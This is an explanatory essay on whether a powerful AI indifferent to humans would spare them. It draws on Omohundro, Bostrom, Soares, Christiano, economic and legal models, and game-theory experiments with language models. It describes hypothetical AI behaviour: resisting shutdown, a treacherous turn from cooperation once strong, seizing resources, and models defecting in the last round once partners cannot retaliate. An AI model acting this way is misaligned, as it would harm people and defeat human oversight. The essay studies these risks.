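An AI might never have cared about people. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. A machine built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off. Unless its designers were especially careful, it would also take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

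The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). His best-known example is the paperclip-making AI, which turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Bostrom thought such an AI would cooperate while it was weak, because people would shut down a machine that misbehaved, and would stop cooperating once it was strong enough to win. He called this change the treacherous turn. In the repeated game, any self-interested player would likewise stop cooperating once its partner could no longer punish it.

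These arguments give an AI a reason to take most of what exists. Humans need very little of it, so the AI might still leave them enough to live on.

### A trillionth of the universe

In 2023 Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *But why would the AI kill us* that an indifferent AI wouldn't leave people even that much. Living things contain energy it could use. If it enclosed the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival to the first. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like horses.

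Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which is roughly one part in 120 billion of the time available if it had ten billion years to expand. Even a very slight preference for human survival would outweigh that loss. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people will spend far more than that on many things they hardly care about.

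An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources to keep humans alive would therefore be giving up at least a thousand times what was needed. Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, mainly because AIs might fight one another. If two equally strong AIs were fighting over everything, and one could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent by wrecking the Earth, its expected gain would be a hundredth of everything. That is ten million times Christiano's highest estimate of the share of resources needed to spare humans in peacetime. He also thought that weak AIs might kill people to carry out threats, and that some AIs might want the Earth in particular or dislike humans.

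Soares doubted that an AI would have even the slight preference. He thought making an AI care a tiny bit about people was almost as hard as making it share human values in general. In a second exchange that year, Christiano answered that humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, do care a little about creatures too weak to affect them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, had listed about ten accidents of human history that might explain this kindness. For example, people needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship. Christiano replied that if so many separate things made humans kinder, other minds would probably have some sources of kindness too. Language models, for instance, learn to imitate people, and developers reward them for at least appearing kind.

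Christiano found one counterargument compelling, which is that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He accepted that if kindness often counts against an AI in training, training will eventually remove that kindness.

Soares also objected that an AI's concern for humans might take a form they would hate. If it granted people's wishes, most of them might ruin themselves. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences meant letting the baby grow up. Soares suspected that humans who met a young alien civilization would be tempted to improve it instead of giving it what it wanted. An AI that liked having humans around might likewise replace them with something it liked better. Christiano thought ordinary kindness was less dangerous than Soares suggested, since people who see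 that someone hates their help usually try to help differently. The exchange made Soares think it slightly more likely that an AI outside human control would keep people alive and distort them.

Our treatment of animals supports both men's arguments. People spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but far more still on raising them for food. Demand for pork harms pigs more than a lack of concern for them does. If AIs resemble us in this respect, Christiano's estimate of how little an AI would gain by killing humans matters more than exactly how much it cares about them.

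Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to a wider audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AIs by training them and can't choose precisely what the AIs will want. Evolution favoured people who sought energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. An AI trained to please people might similarly come to want something that only resembles pleasing them and doesn't require any people. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider whether an AI might keep humans as workers, trading partners or pets, and argue that free and healthy humans would hardly ever be the most efficient way to get what the AI wanted. This is a strong argument against relying on human usefulness, but it is much weaker against an AI that cares, even slightly, about existing people.

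### Taxing humans instead of robbing them

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks whether self-interest could restrain an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. In his example, the AI wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. If a government can punish theft, and people lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI will buy the zinc. If the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move their production to a rival's territory. A patient AI will then limit what it takes so that they stay.

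If people have nowhere to go, the AI can behave like Olson's autocrat, who taxes his subjects so that they keep producing. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year from people with little reason to work, and *T* what it gets each year by taxing them. With *w* as the weight on the next year, taxing is at least as good as taking everything if

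*w* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the threshold for *w* is 0.5. At *w* = 0.9, the AI gets 60 by taxing and 28 by taking everything. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

If human output becomes less valuable to the AI, so that all three amounts fall to a tenth or even a millionth of what they were, the fraction doesn't change and the threshold is still 0.5. So in Thompson's model a patient AI would keep taxing people whose output it barely wanted. But the model leaves out what the AI could do with their land, energy and materials if they were gone. Suppose its own machines could use these to produce 3 units a year, starting the year after it takes everything. The AI would then compare the tax with those 3 units, instead of the 2 it would get from discouraged workers.

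| Value of human output, compared with the start | AI's total from taxing humans (*w* = 0.9) | AI's total from replacing them (*w* = 0.9) | Lowest *w* at which it taxes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 37 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 45 | 34.5 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 36 | 33 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 30 | 32 | none below 1 |
| 25% | 15 | 29.5 | none |

When human output has lost half its value, the tax brings in 3 a year, no more than the machines would. If the value falls further, a more patient AI is more dangerous because it gains more by replacing people. At a quarter of the original value, it gains 14.5 if *w* is 0.9 and 149.5 if *w* is 0.99.

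Thompson's last case is an AI that will have only one chance to take anything. People can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, because the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance. If buying the zinc is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 4, it will pay as long as it values a later delivery at least 80 per cent as much as an immediate one. Thompson took the idea from a study of how people in west central Africa traded with bandits before colonial rule.

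But in this case Thompson's AI can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. A much stronger party could also use threats to make them work. Thompson discusses slavery in his conclusion, and argues that a patient owner would give slaves food, health care and education if these raised their output. That protection would also disappear if machines could produce more with the same resources.

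Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them through pollution or other side effects. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more they would want to find a way. But they could not pay an AI that wanted nothing they had, however much they wished to.

### Contracts and legal rights

Several writers want to use the law to make peaceful trade more attractive to AIs than conflict. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that the law treats an AI as its owner's property. A company may delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's, so the AI has reason to attack first, and humans have reason to attack before it does. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma,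 and a treaty wouldn't solve it, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them, as corporations can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each side gains 3 units from every trade, it gains more from 1,667 trades than the 5,000 units it would get from a successful attack.

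This calculation ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the AI is patient. If *w* is the weight the AI gives the next trade relative to the current one, all future trades together are worth at most 3/(1 − *w*), so they can't exceed 5,000 unless *w* is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day would have to value a trade a year away at about 80 per cent or more of a trade today. This condition is easy to meet if the AI makes thousands of trades a day, but much harder if humans have only an occasional service to sell.

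Even when trading is worth more than attacking, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help by showing them that humans intend to cooperate.

Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein's answer, which Thompson shares, is comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better itself.

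This works if the AI is short of something that people don't need, such as specialized computer chips. If it is short of energy, which the workers also use, Salib and Goldstein expect it to seize the world's power supply and leave them to starve. Soares objects more generally in *But why would the AI kill us* that an AI has no reason to trade with a person once it can turn the person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone it doesn't have to pay.

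The destruction caused by war may protect people for longer than trade does. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both should prefer a peace that gives them more. But if the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5 per cent, it could expect about 90 per cent and would demand at least that much. To keep war damaging for an AI, Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if one attacked. They would also forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight.

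Their proposal is for AIs that are dangerous but still have something to lose. They don't claim that rights would restrain an AI that could win with almost no losses and gained nothing from trade. If the first AIs that humans consider for rights are already that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." The proposal might make humans safer until AIs become independent of them, but it gives an already independent AI no reason to spare anyone.

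Two other papers extend the case for rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that humans could shut down a dangerous AI at least as safely if AIs had rights, because legal systems already resolve conflicts between people's rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) would let AIs own the computing power they need and their own weights, the numbers that training produces and that define a model. It argues that a superintelligence with these rights would stay loyal because the agreement would protect AIs from one another as well as from humans. This gives AIs a good reason to have laws, but, like the providers in Vanderschraaf's game, they could protect one another just as well with rules that left out the helpless.

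### Sparing the weak in case someone stronger appears

Even an AI that humans can't threaten might be at risk from other AIs. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the economist Joshua Gans, considers a paperclip-making AI that has to create other AIs to gather resources for it. As Thompson summarizes the argument, the AI might decide not to create them because it couldn't be sure of controlling them. That restraint would make humans safer, but an AI that solved the control problem would no longer have this reason for it.

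A more direct argument is that an AI should spare humans in case it later meets a stronger party that will treat it as it treated them. Let *c* be the share of its resources the AI gives up by sparing humans, *L* the share it could lose to the stronger party by killing them, and *p* the chance of that loss. The AI gains by sparing them if *pL* is greater than *c*. If *c* is a billionth, as in Christiano's highest estimate, and *L* is a half, any *p* above two in a billion is enough.

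Christiano suggested that people who kept control of AI could run simulations in which AIs mistakenly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that really had won might then worry that it was in a simulation. Soares thought such arguments were fairly implausible, but he didn't claim to be certain that they failed.

The argument works only if the stronger party cares how the AI treated humans. If that party is selfish, it has a reason to care only if it fears someone stronger still, and so on upwards. A party that knew it was the strongest would have no such reason. If everyone knew who that was, the argument would fail at each level below, just as cooperation unravels when players know which round is the last. The argument can work only if nobody is sure of being the strongest.

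This reasoning also shares a problem with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Some other god might punish believers, and some stronger party might likewise punish an AI for wasting resources on humans. The AI therefore has a reason to spare humans only if it thinks a kind judge is at least slightly more likely than a hostile one. The possible judge would then play the role that Heaven played for Mozi, but an AI that became certain no stronger party existed would no longer fear punishment.

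### Byrnes on the reward of imagined approval

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks that most people keep social norms for another reason, which he calls Approval Reward and describes in the December 2025 post *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. When a man and his friend Zoe are paying attention to each other, he feels good if she is pleased and bad if she is displeased. He gets a weaker version of this feeling when he only imagines what Zoe would think of him, so he can feel proud of keeping a promise that nobody else knows about.

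An ordinary reward wouldn't have this effect. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and would break them when it expected to get away with it. Approval Reward differs because the brain's reward system responds to what a person is thinking, as well as to what he does and what others see. Even if Zoe never learns of a theft, the thief's reward system still responds when he imagines her reaction.

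If Byrnes is right, this is how an internalized norm works in most people. It would explain why so many of the Swiss students in the dice experiment told the truth in private. But the theory is speculative, since it relies on groups of brain cells that Byrnes has proposed but nobody has yet identified.

Byrnes expects different kinds of AI to differ greatly in this respect:

- **Language models** learn by imitating people who have Approval Reward, and they act to some extent as if they had it too. Pessimists think this behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because when he wrote the post he didn't expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence.
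- **Agents that learn mainly from rewards**, without imitating people, won't have it unless programmers build it in, and nobody knows how to do that yet.
- **Ideal utility maximizers**, the agents in many theoretical arguments about AI risk, can't have it at all under the usual assumptions. They value outcomes, and they value having a particular desire only because it helps to bring an outcome about.

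Language models only partly fit the first group, because developers also train them with rewards for completing tasks. The more a model's abilities come from those rewards instead of from imitation, the less reassuring it is that the model began by imitating humans.

The effect of Approval Reward also depends on whose approval matters. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and find 40-year-olds embarrassing. An AI with this drive might care what other AIs thought and ignore humans. One reader of his post reported choosing a fictional character to replace the person whose approval they imagined, and then feeling proud of selfish acts. An AI able to alter itself might make such a switch even more easily.

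The drive also matters for legal protection. Byrnes estimates that about 99 per cent of people want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, and argues that courts and police forces work only because of these people. H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about the officials of a legal system. If AIs without this motive came to run the courts, Salib and Goldstein's contracts would protect humans only as long as enforcing the contracts benefited the AIs.

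### Human-like motives and maternal care

In his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's fear that training will produce alien motives. He accepts that it might, but doubts that alien motives must lead to disaster. He argues that an AI only needs to refuse to seize power in the situations it actually meets, which it might do for reasons no human has. Its values don't have to be so good that people could trust it to redesign the universe.

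This seems right, and it makes the task easier, because an AI that wouldn't take control from people could leave them safe without loving them. But it would have to refuse even when seizing power would be easy and would advance its other goals. Copying human motives more closely wouldn't guarantee that, since many humans have seized power when they could.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed giving AIs something like maternal instincts. He argued that people won't be able to keep much smarter AIs submissive, and the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He said he didn't know how to give AIs such instincts, but he expected that most AIs that had them wouldn't want to remove them, because they wouldn't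 want people to die.

Hinton's example fits because parental care doesn't depend on getting anything back. An AI that cared for people like that would have no reason to stop when they became useless to it. But mothers care mainly for their own children, and the AI would have to care like that for eight billion people who are not its offspring.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, said that Hinton's framing was wrong and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Her objection resembles Soares's worry about unwelcome kindness. A loving mother overrules her baby all the time, and this is acceptable partly because the baby will grow up. A superintelligence caring for adults might overrule them permanently.

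Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He said he had long proposed something similar: building AIs around fixed objectives that include empathy and submission to humans. This design would not rely on whatever motives an AI picked up in training, but someone would still have to define empathy precisely enough to build it in.

Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, preferred to build collaborative relationships between humans and AIs. These would protect people in the long run only if the AI kept valuing them after they had stopped contributing anything. Gauthier's hope that partners would come to care about one another has the same limit. Hinton's proposal also requires an AI that values people in this way, and nobody knows how to build one.

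## Language models in one-shot and repeated games, 2023–2026

Researchers can already test, on a small scale, whether language models keep cooperating after cooperation stops benefiting them. They have models play the games that economists use to study people. They give a model the rules and any earlier results, and it replies with its choice.

The earliest tests gave mixed results (reviewed in van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Elif Akata and colleagues found in 2023 that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, which is the strategy known as GRIM. Nicolò Fontana and colleagues had three other models play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random. Two of them, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, cooperated more than people usually do and tolerated occasional defections.

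### Reasoning and free-riding

These models answered straight away, but since late 2024 developers have also released reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Some psychologists had claimed that reflection makes people more selfish, and Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, asked whether reasoning does the same to models. They used a one-shot public goods game in which each of four players either keeps a sum or pays it into a common pot, which is then doubled and divided equally among all four. A player who pays in $1 gets only 50 cents of it back, but if everyone pays in, they all double their money.

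GPT-4o contributed 96 times out of 100 when it answered directly, but only 33 times out of 100 when it first had to work through 15 steps of reasoning that it drew up itself. In one trial with five steps, the last step was to consider uncertainty and secure its own interest, so some of the selfishness was already in the plan.

Li and Shirado also compared models from four developers with and without built-in reasoning. Each cell gives the result without reasoning first.

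| Models | Cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma | Paid into the common pot | Average share given in a dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

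Models cooperated less with reasoning in every pair, but Claude's cooperation hardly changed in the first two games, so reasoning doesn't have to lead to defection. When it does, everyone can end up with less. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and taking a share of GPT-4o's contributions.

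Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found much the same in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round, and could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4. Models without built-in reasoning never contributed 5 tokens or fewer, but o1-mini did so 69 per cent of the time. However, o3-mini, also a reasoning model, contributed more on average when the researchers let it reason for longer, rising from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its choices were also more extreme at the high setting, with almost 30 per cent at 5 tokens or fewer.

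Newer models still defect in one-shot games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. The other eight, all newer, defected essentially every time. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In repeated games, by contrast, reasoning was associated with little or no drop in cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without reasoning and 39.3 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent with reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 cooperated slightly more than V3. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026)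 found that, over 20 rounds, three recent reasoning models cooperated between 52 and 57 per cent of the time, and three older models between 43 and 57 per cent.

A selfish player who reasons well would behave this way, defecting against a stranger it will meet once and cooperating with a partner who can retaliate. A player that was sincerely loyal to its partners but felt it owed strangers nothing would do the same. To tell the two apart, researchers need to see how a player treats a partner who has cooperated but can no longer retaliate.

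### The last of ten rounds

Affonso's study, the largest of these experiments, covers 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials. Ten of the games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number.

The partner cannot punish a defection in round ten because it is the last round, just as in a one-shot game. With the usual payoffs, a player who still cooperates with a cooperating partner gives up 2 points so that the partner gets 3 instead of 0. The last round is the closest these games come to the moment when an AI stops needing someone it has worked with.

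The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, averaged over the cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate never fell below 54 per cent in the first nine rounds, but it defected in the last round of every game. Affonso compares this to a player who builds a good reputation to exploit it at the end. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round, so its last round adds no information. Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in the last round as in the one before, and far more often than people, who typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds.

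It would be easy to read 57 per cent as meaning that Opus 4.6 betrayed its partner in the other 43 per cent of games, but that is probably wrong. The most capable models in the study played only against scripted opponents. The prisoner's dilemmas had 13 scripts, and eight of them, such as tit-for-tat, keep cooperating with a partner who does. The others include one that always defects and one that chooses at random. Across all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. If eight scripts had just cooperated and five had just defected, these rates would give

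(8 × 92.8 + 5 × 4.5)/13 ≈ 59 per cent.

That is very close to the actual figure. Opus 4.6 seems to have treated the last round like any other, cooperating with the opponents that had cooperated with it and defecting against the rest.

Each of these models played against each script only once per game, so the samples are small. The figure for Opus 4.6 corresponds to 41 games out of 72, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points, far too small to explain the gap between Opus and Gemini. A supplementary note mentions samples as small as seven games, which doesn't fit the percentages. The ten-game average also includes games in which a selfish player might hold back even at the end. In one of them, players harvest a shared resource and all get nothing if together they take too much.

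In their experiment, de Melo and colleagues looked separately at partners who had been generous. With these partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the twentieth and last round, and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the researchers had described the partner as cooperative beforehand. If they had described it as competitive, Gemini's choice depended partly on the facial expressions in pictures of the partner. So Gemini's zero in Affonso's study isn't a fixed feature of the model family.

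Last-round defection also appears in older models. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation collapsed in the final rounds for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes a Mixtral model that defected in a three-round game, even though its output cited its partner's perfect record, because no rounds remained for reciprocity. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent moved slightly away from cooperation in round nine, then in the final round chose exactly the number that maximized its own profit. Cooperation does not collapse this way when models aren't told which round is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) hid the length of a 15-round game from the players, and cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent.

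### After a defection, and after an upgrade

Most models in Affonso's study retaliated. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 0.3 per cent of the time after a defection. GPT-4o mini was more forgiving, cooperating 67.2 per cent of the time after cooperation and 18.3 per cent after a defection. GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its opponent did. Llama 3.3 cooperated more often after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent), so an opponent could do better by defecting.

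If Opus 4.6 has internalized a norm, it seems to be one of returning cooperation even when the partner can no longer reward it. As Barry objected, such a norm leaves out people with nothing to contribute. A defector could have cooperated, so these games don't show how Opus 4.6 would treat somebody who couldn't cooperate at all.

Cooperation rates can differ widely between a model and its successor. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 50.3 per cent of rounds, GPT-4.1 mini in 38.5 per cent and GPT-5 mini in 6.3 per cent. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for 2.5 and 56.8 for 3. Affonso describes OpenAI's decline as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Not every later OpenAI model had a low rate, as GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Anthropic's four larger models each cooperated between 69 and 71.5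 per cent of the time, and its smaller Haiku model about 40 per cent.

A company that tested one version of a model would therefore learn little about the next. Likewise, these studies tested only models released before mid-2026, so they provide little evidence about later ones.

### Strangers and powerless partners

A model that cooperates only because its partner can retaliate should cooperate less when its partner keeps changing. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares five small open models with human players, who cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in all 100 rounds either way. Gemma's cooperation fell slightly, from 93 to 88 per cent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

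This is weak evidence of kindness to strangers. The prompt told the models to maximize their own points, so a model that cooperated every time may have failed to follow the instructions or understand the game. The models were also old and small, and the changing partner was really another model without a memory.

Kundu and colleagues found that most of the newer models would cooperate with a stranger if told that the stranger was similar enough to them. They gave each model a similarity score from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, switching completely somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but never at higher scores.

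The models' written reasoning explains the change. Many treated the score as the chance, *p*, that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating brings an average of 3*p* points and defecting brings *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Either way, it is self-interested. Kundu and colleagues found that the models almost always mentioned their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. An AI that reasoned like this might cooperate with copies of itself and see no reason to cooperate with humans, whose decisions are less like its own.

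In the dictator game, where the other party has no power, models look much more generous. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues tested eight models in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), and most usually split the money evenly. When Grok, Gemini and Llama departed from an even split, they often gave away most of the money. Only Qwen leaned noticeably towards keeping more for itself. But some of the reasoning models in Li and Shirado's experiment gave only about as much as people do, and o1 gave nothing in 16 per cent of trials.

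Li and Shirado also tested whether models would give up some of their own money to punish a player who had treated a third party badly. GPT-4o did so 98 times out of 100, and o1 did so 59 times. Vanderschraaf's scheme for protecting the helpless depends on players who will punish in this way.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) starts from the case of an advanced species that meets a much weaker one and must decide whether to share with it or take everything. Each player in the game is a written strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read the strategies in pairs and worked out what each would do as dictator to the other. Of the nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, and the one that always took everything came last.

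Conditional sharing won because every strategy also played as a recipient, facing dictators who could read it. In Glass's scoring, sharing takes 0.68 points from the dictator and gives the recipient 3.43, so a strategy gains by sharing with up to five others if that persuades one more to share with it. But a strategy that was always the dictator would lose 0.68 points each time it shared and get nothing back, so it would score best by taking everything. In this game, then, a strong party has reason to share only if it might later be the weak one. The model was only interpreting strategies that people had written, so the results don't show what it would do with such power itself.

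### From moves to motives

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's larger models may value cooperation for its own sake, but this calls for caution because small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma and 8.3 per cent of the time in Affonso's repeated games, though expecting to play the same partner again ought to make cooperation more attractive. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away much more when the prompt offered it "BTC" than when it offered "Bitcoin". *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models gave more in a dictator game after the researchers induced sadness.

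In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues gave small models characters to play, and the models with trusting or dutiful characters cooperated most. The paper also cites a study in which models cooperated more in English than in Arabic or Mandarin. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that one model's cooperation fell from 86 to 9 per cent in one game as the prompt included more of the history, but stayed at 100 per cent in another.

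The models' training data also includes writing about these games. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but the standard version kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Axelrod made famous. The reasoning models in the experiment by de Melo and colleagues mentioned tit-for-tat by name. A model may recognize the prisoner's dilemma and give the textbook answer, which is to defect in a one-shot game, or recognize a question about sharing and give the polite answer, which is half.

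In Li and Shirado's experiments, DeepSeek V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas but gave dictator-game recipients 49 per cent of the money. Concern for the other player doesn't easily explain both results, since in a typical prisoner's dilemma a small sacrifice brings the partner a much larger gain. The model might have expected its partner to defect, but recall of answers from its training data would explain the results at least as well.

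Last-round cooperation could also mean that a model hasn't noticed the last round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes in a ten-round public goods game. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but they didn't cut their contributions in the final round, even when the prompt pointed it out. Teo concludes that the models respond to the general type of game and don't work out what to do in each round.

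This explanation is less convincing for the larger Claude models. Working backwards from round ten to round one takes several steps, but to defect in round ten a model only has to recognise that no rounds follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in the last round as in the one before, so it evidently responded to the end of the game. De Melo and colleagues also gave their models a game in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the other does. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time, while older models did so about 60 per cent of the time. Sonnet 4.6 therefore seems able to work out what it gives up by cooperating in the last round. Affonso accepts that the Claude models may still tend not to apply that kind of reasoning to cooperation, and the study can't distinguish this from valuing cooperation.

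The models' explanations are only limited evidence of why they played as they did. Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words of reasoning and GPT-5 Nano used it 0.2 times, which is consistent with how they played. But de Melo and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice.

The most serious problem with these experiments is that nothing is at stake. The points buy nothing, so a model that gives up 2 of them in round ten, or half of an imaginary $10, hasn't made a sacrifice in any ordinary sense. A defection also doesn't hurt anyone when the partner is a script. Bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar, and GPT-5 Nano's record in these games doesn't show that it would cheat a customer. But Gemini 3 Pro's record shows that a model can learn to cooperate for exactly as long as its partner can punish it, though so far it has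 done so only for points.

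## Training and testing models for norms that hold without enforcement, 2024–2026

Developers now publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, but they disagree about whether a model should have its own values. Anthropic wants Claude to hold good values sincerely, and keeps human oversight as a safeguard in case the training goes wrong. Microsoft puts human control first.

### Good values or human control

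In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues consider building a model that has no values of its own and cares only about obeying an outside authority. Such a model might refuse to help with a biological weapon because its developer forbids it, not because people would die. They see an advantage in this, since the model would be less likely to resist correction if it had no values of its own to defend. But if it ever stopped caring about obedience, nothing else would restrain it. They also worry that training a model to be obedient could make it indifferent in other ways.

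Anthropic's constitution asks Claude for both safety and good values. Anthropic's summary of the document puts safety ahead of ethics, and defines safety as not undermining appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". Oversight lets people correct the model if its values turn out badly, and the values are supposed to protect people if oversight fails. Askell and colleagues hope that even a Claude that had rejected oversight would treat people with decency and care.

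They also give Claude reasons for what they ask. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to use good judgment in new situations, models need to understand why developers want certain behaviour. Giving reasons seems sensible, since extending a norm to new cases is one sign of having internalized it. It also gives the model arguments to disagree with, which could matter if Dale and Saad are right about the effects of debunking.

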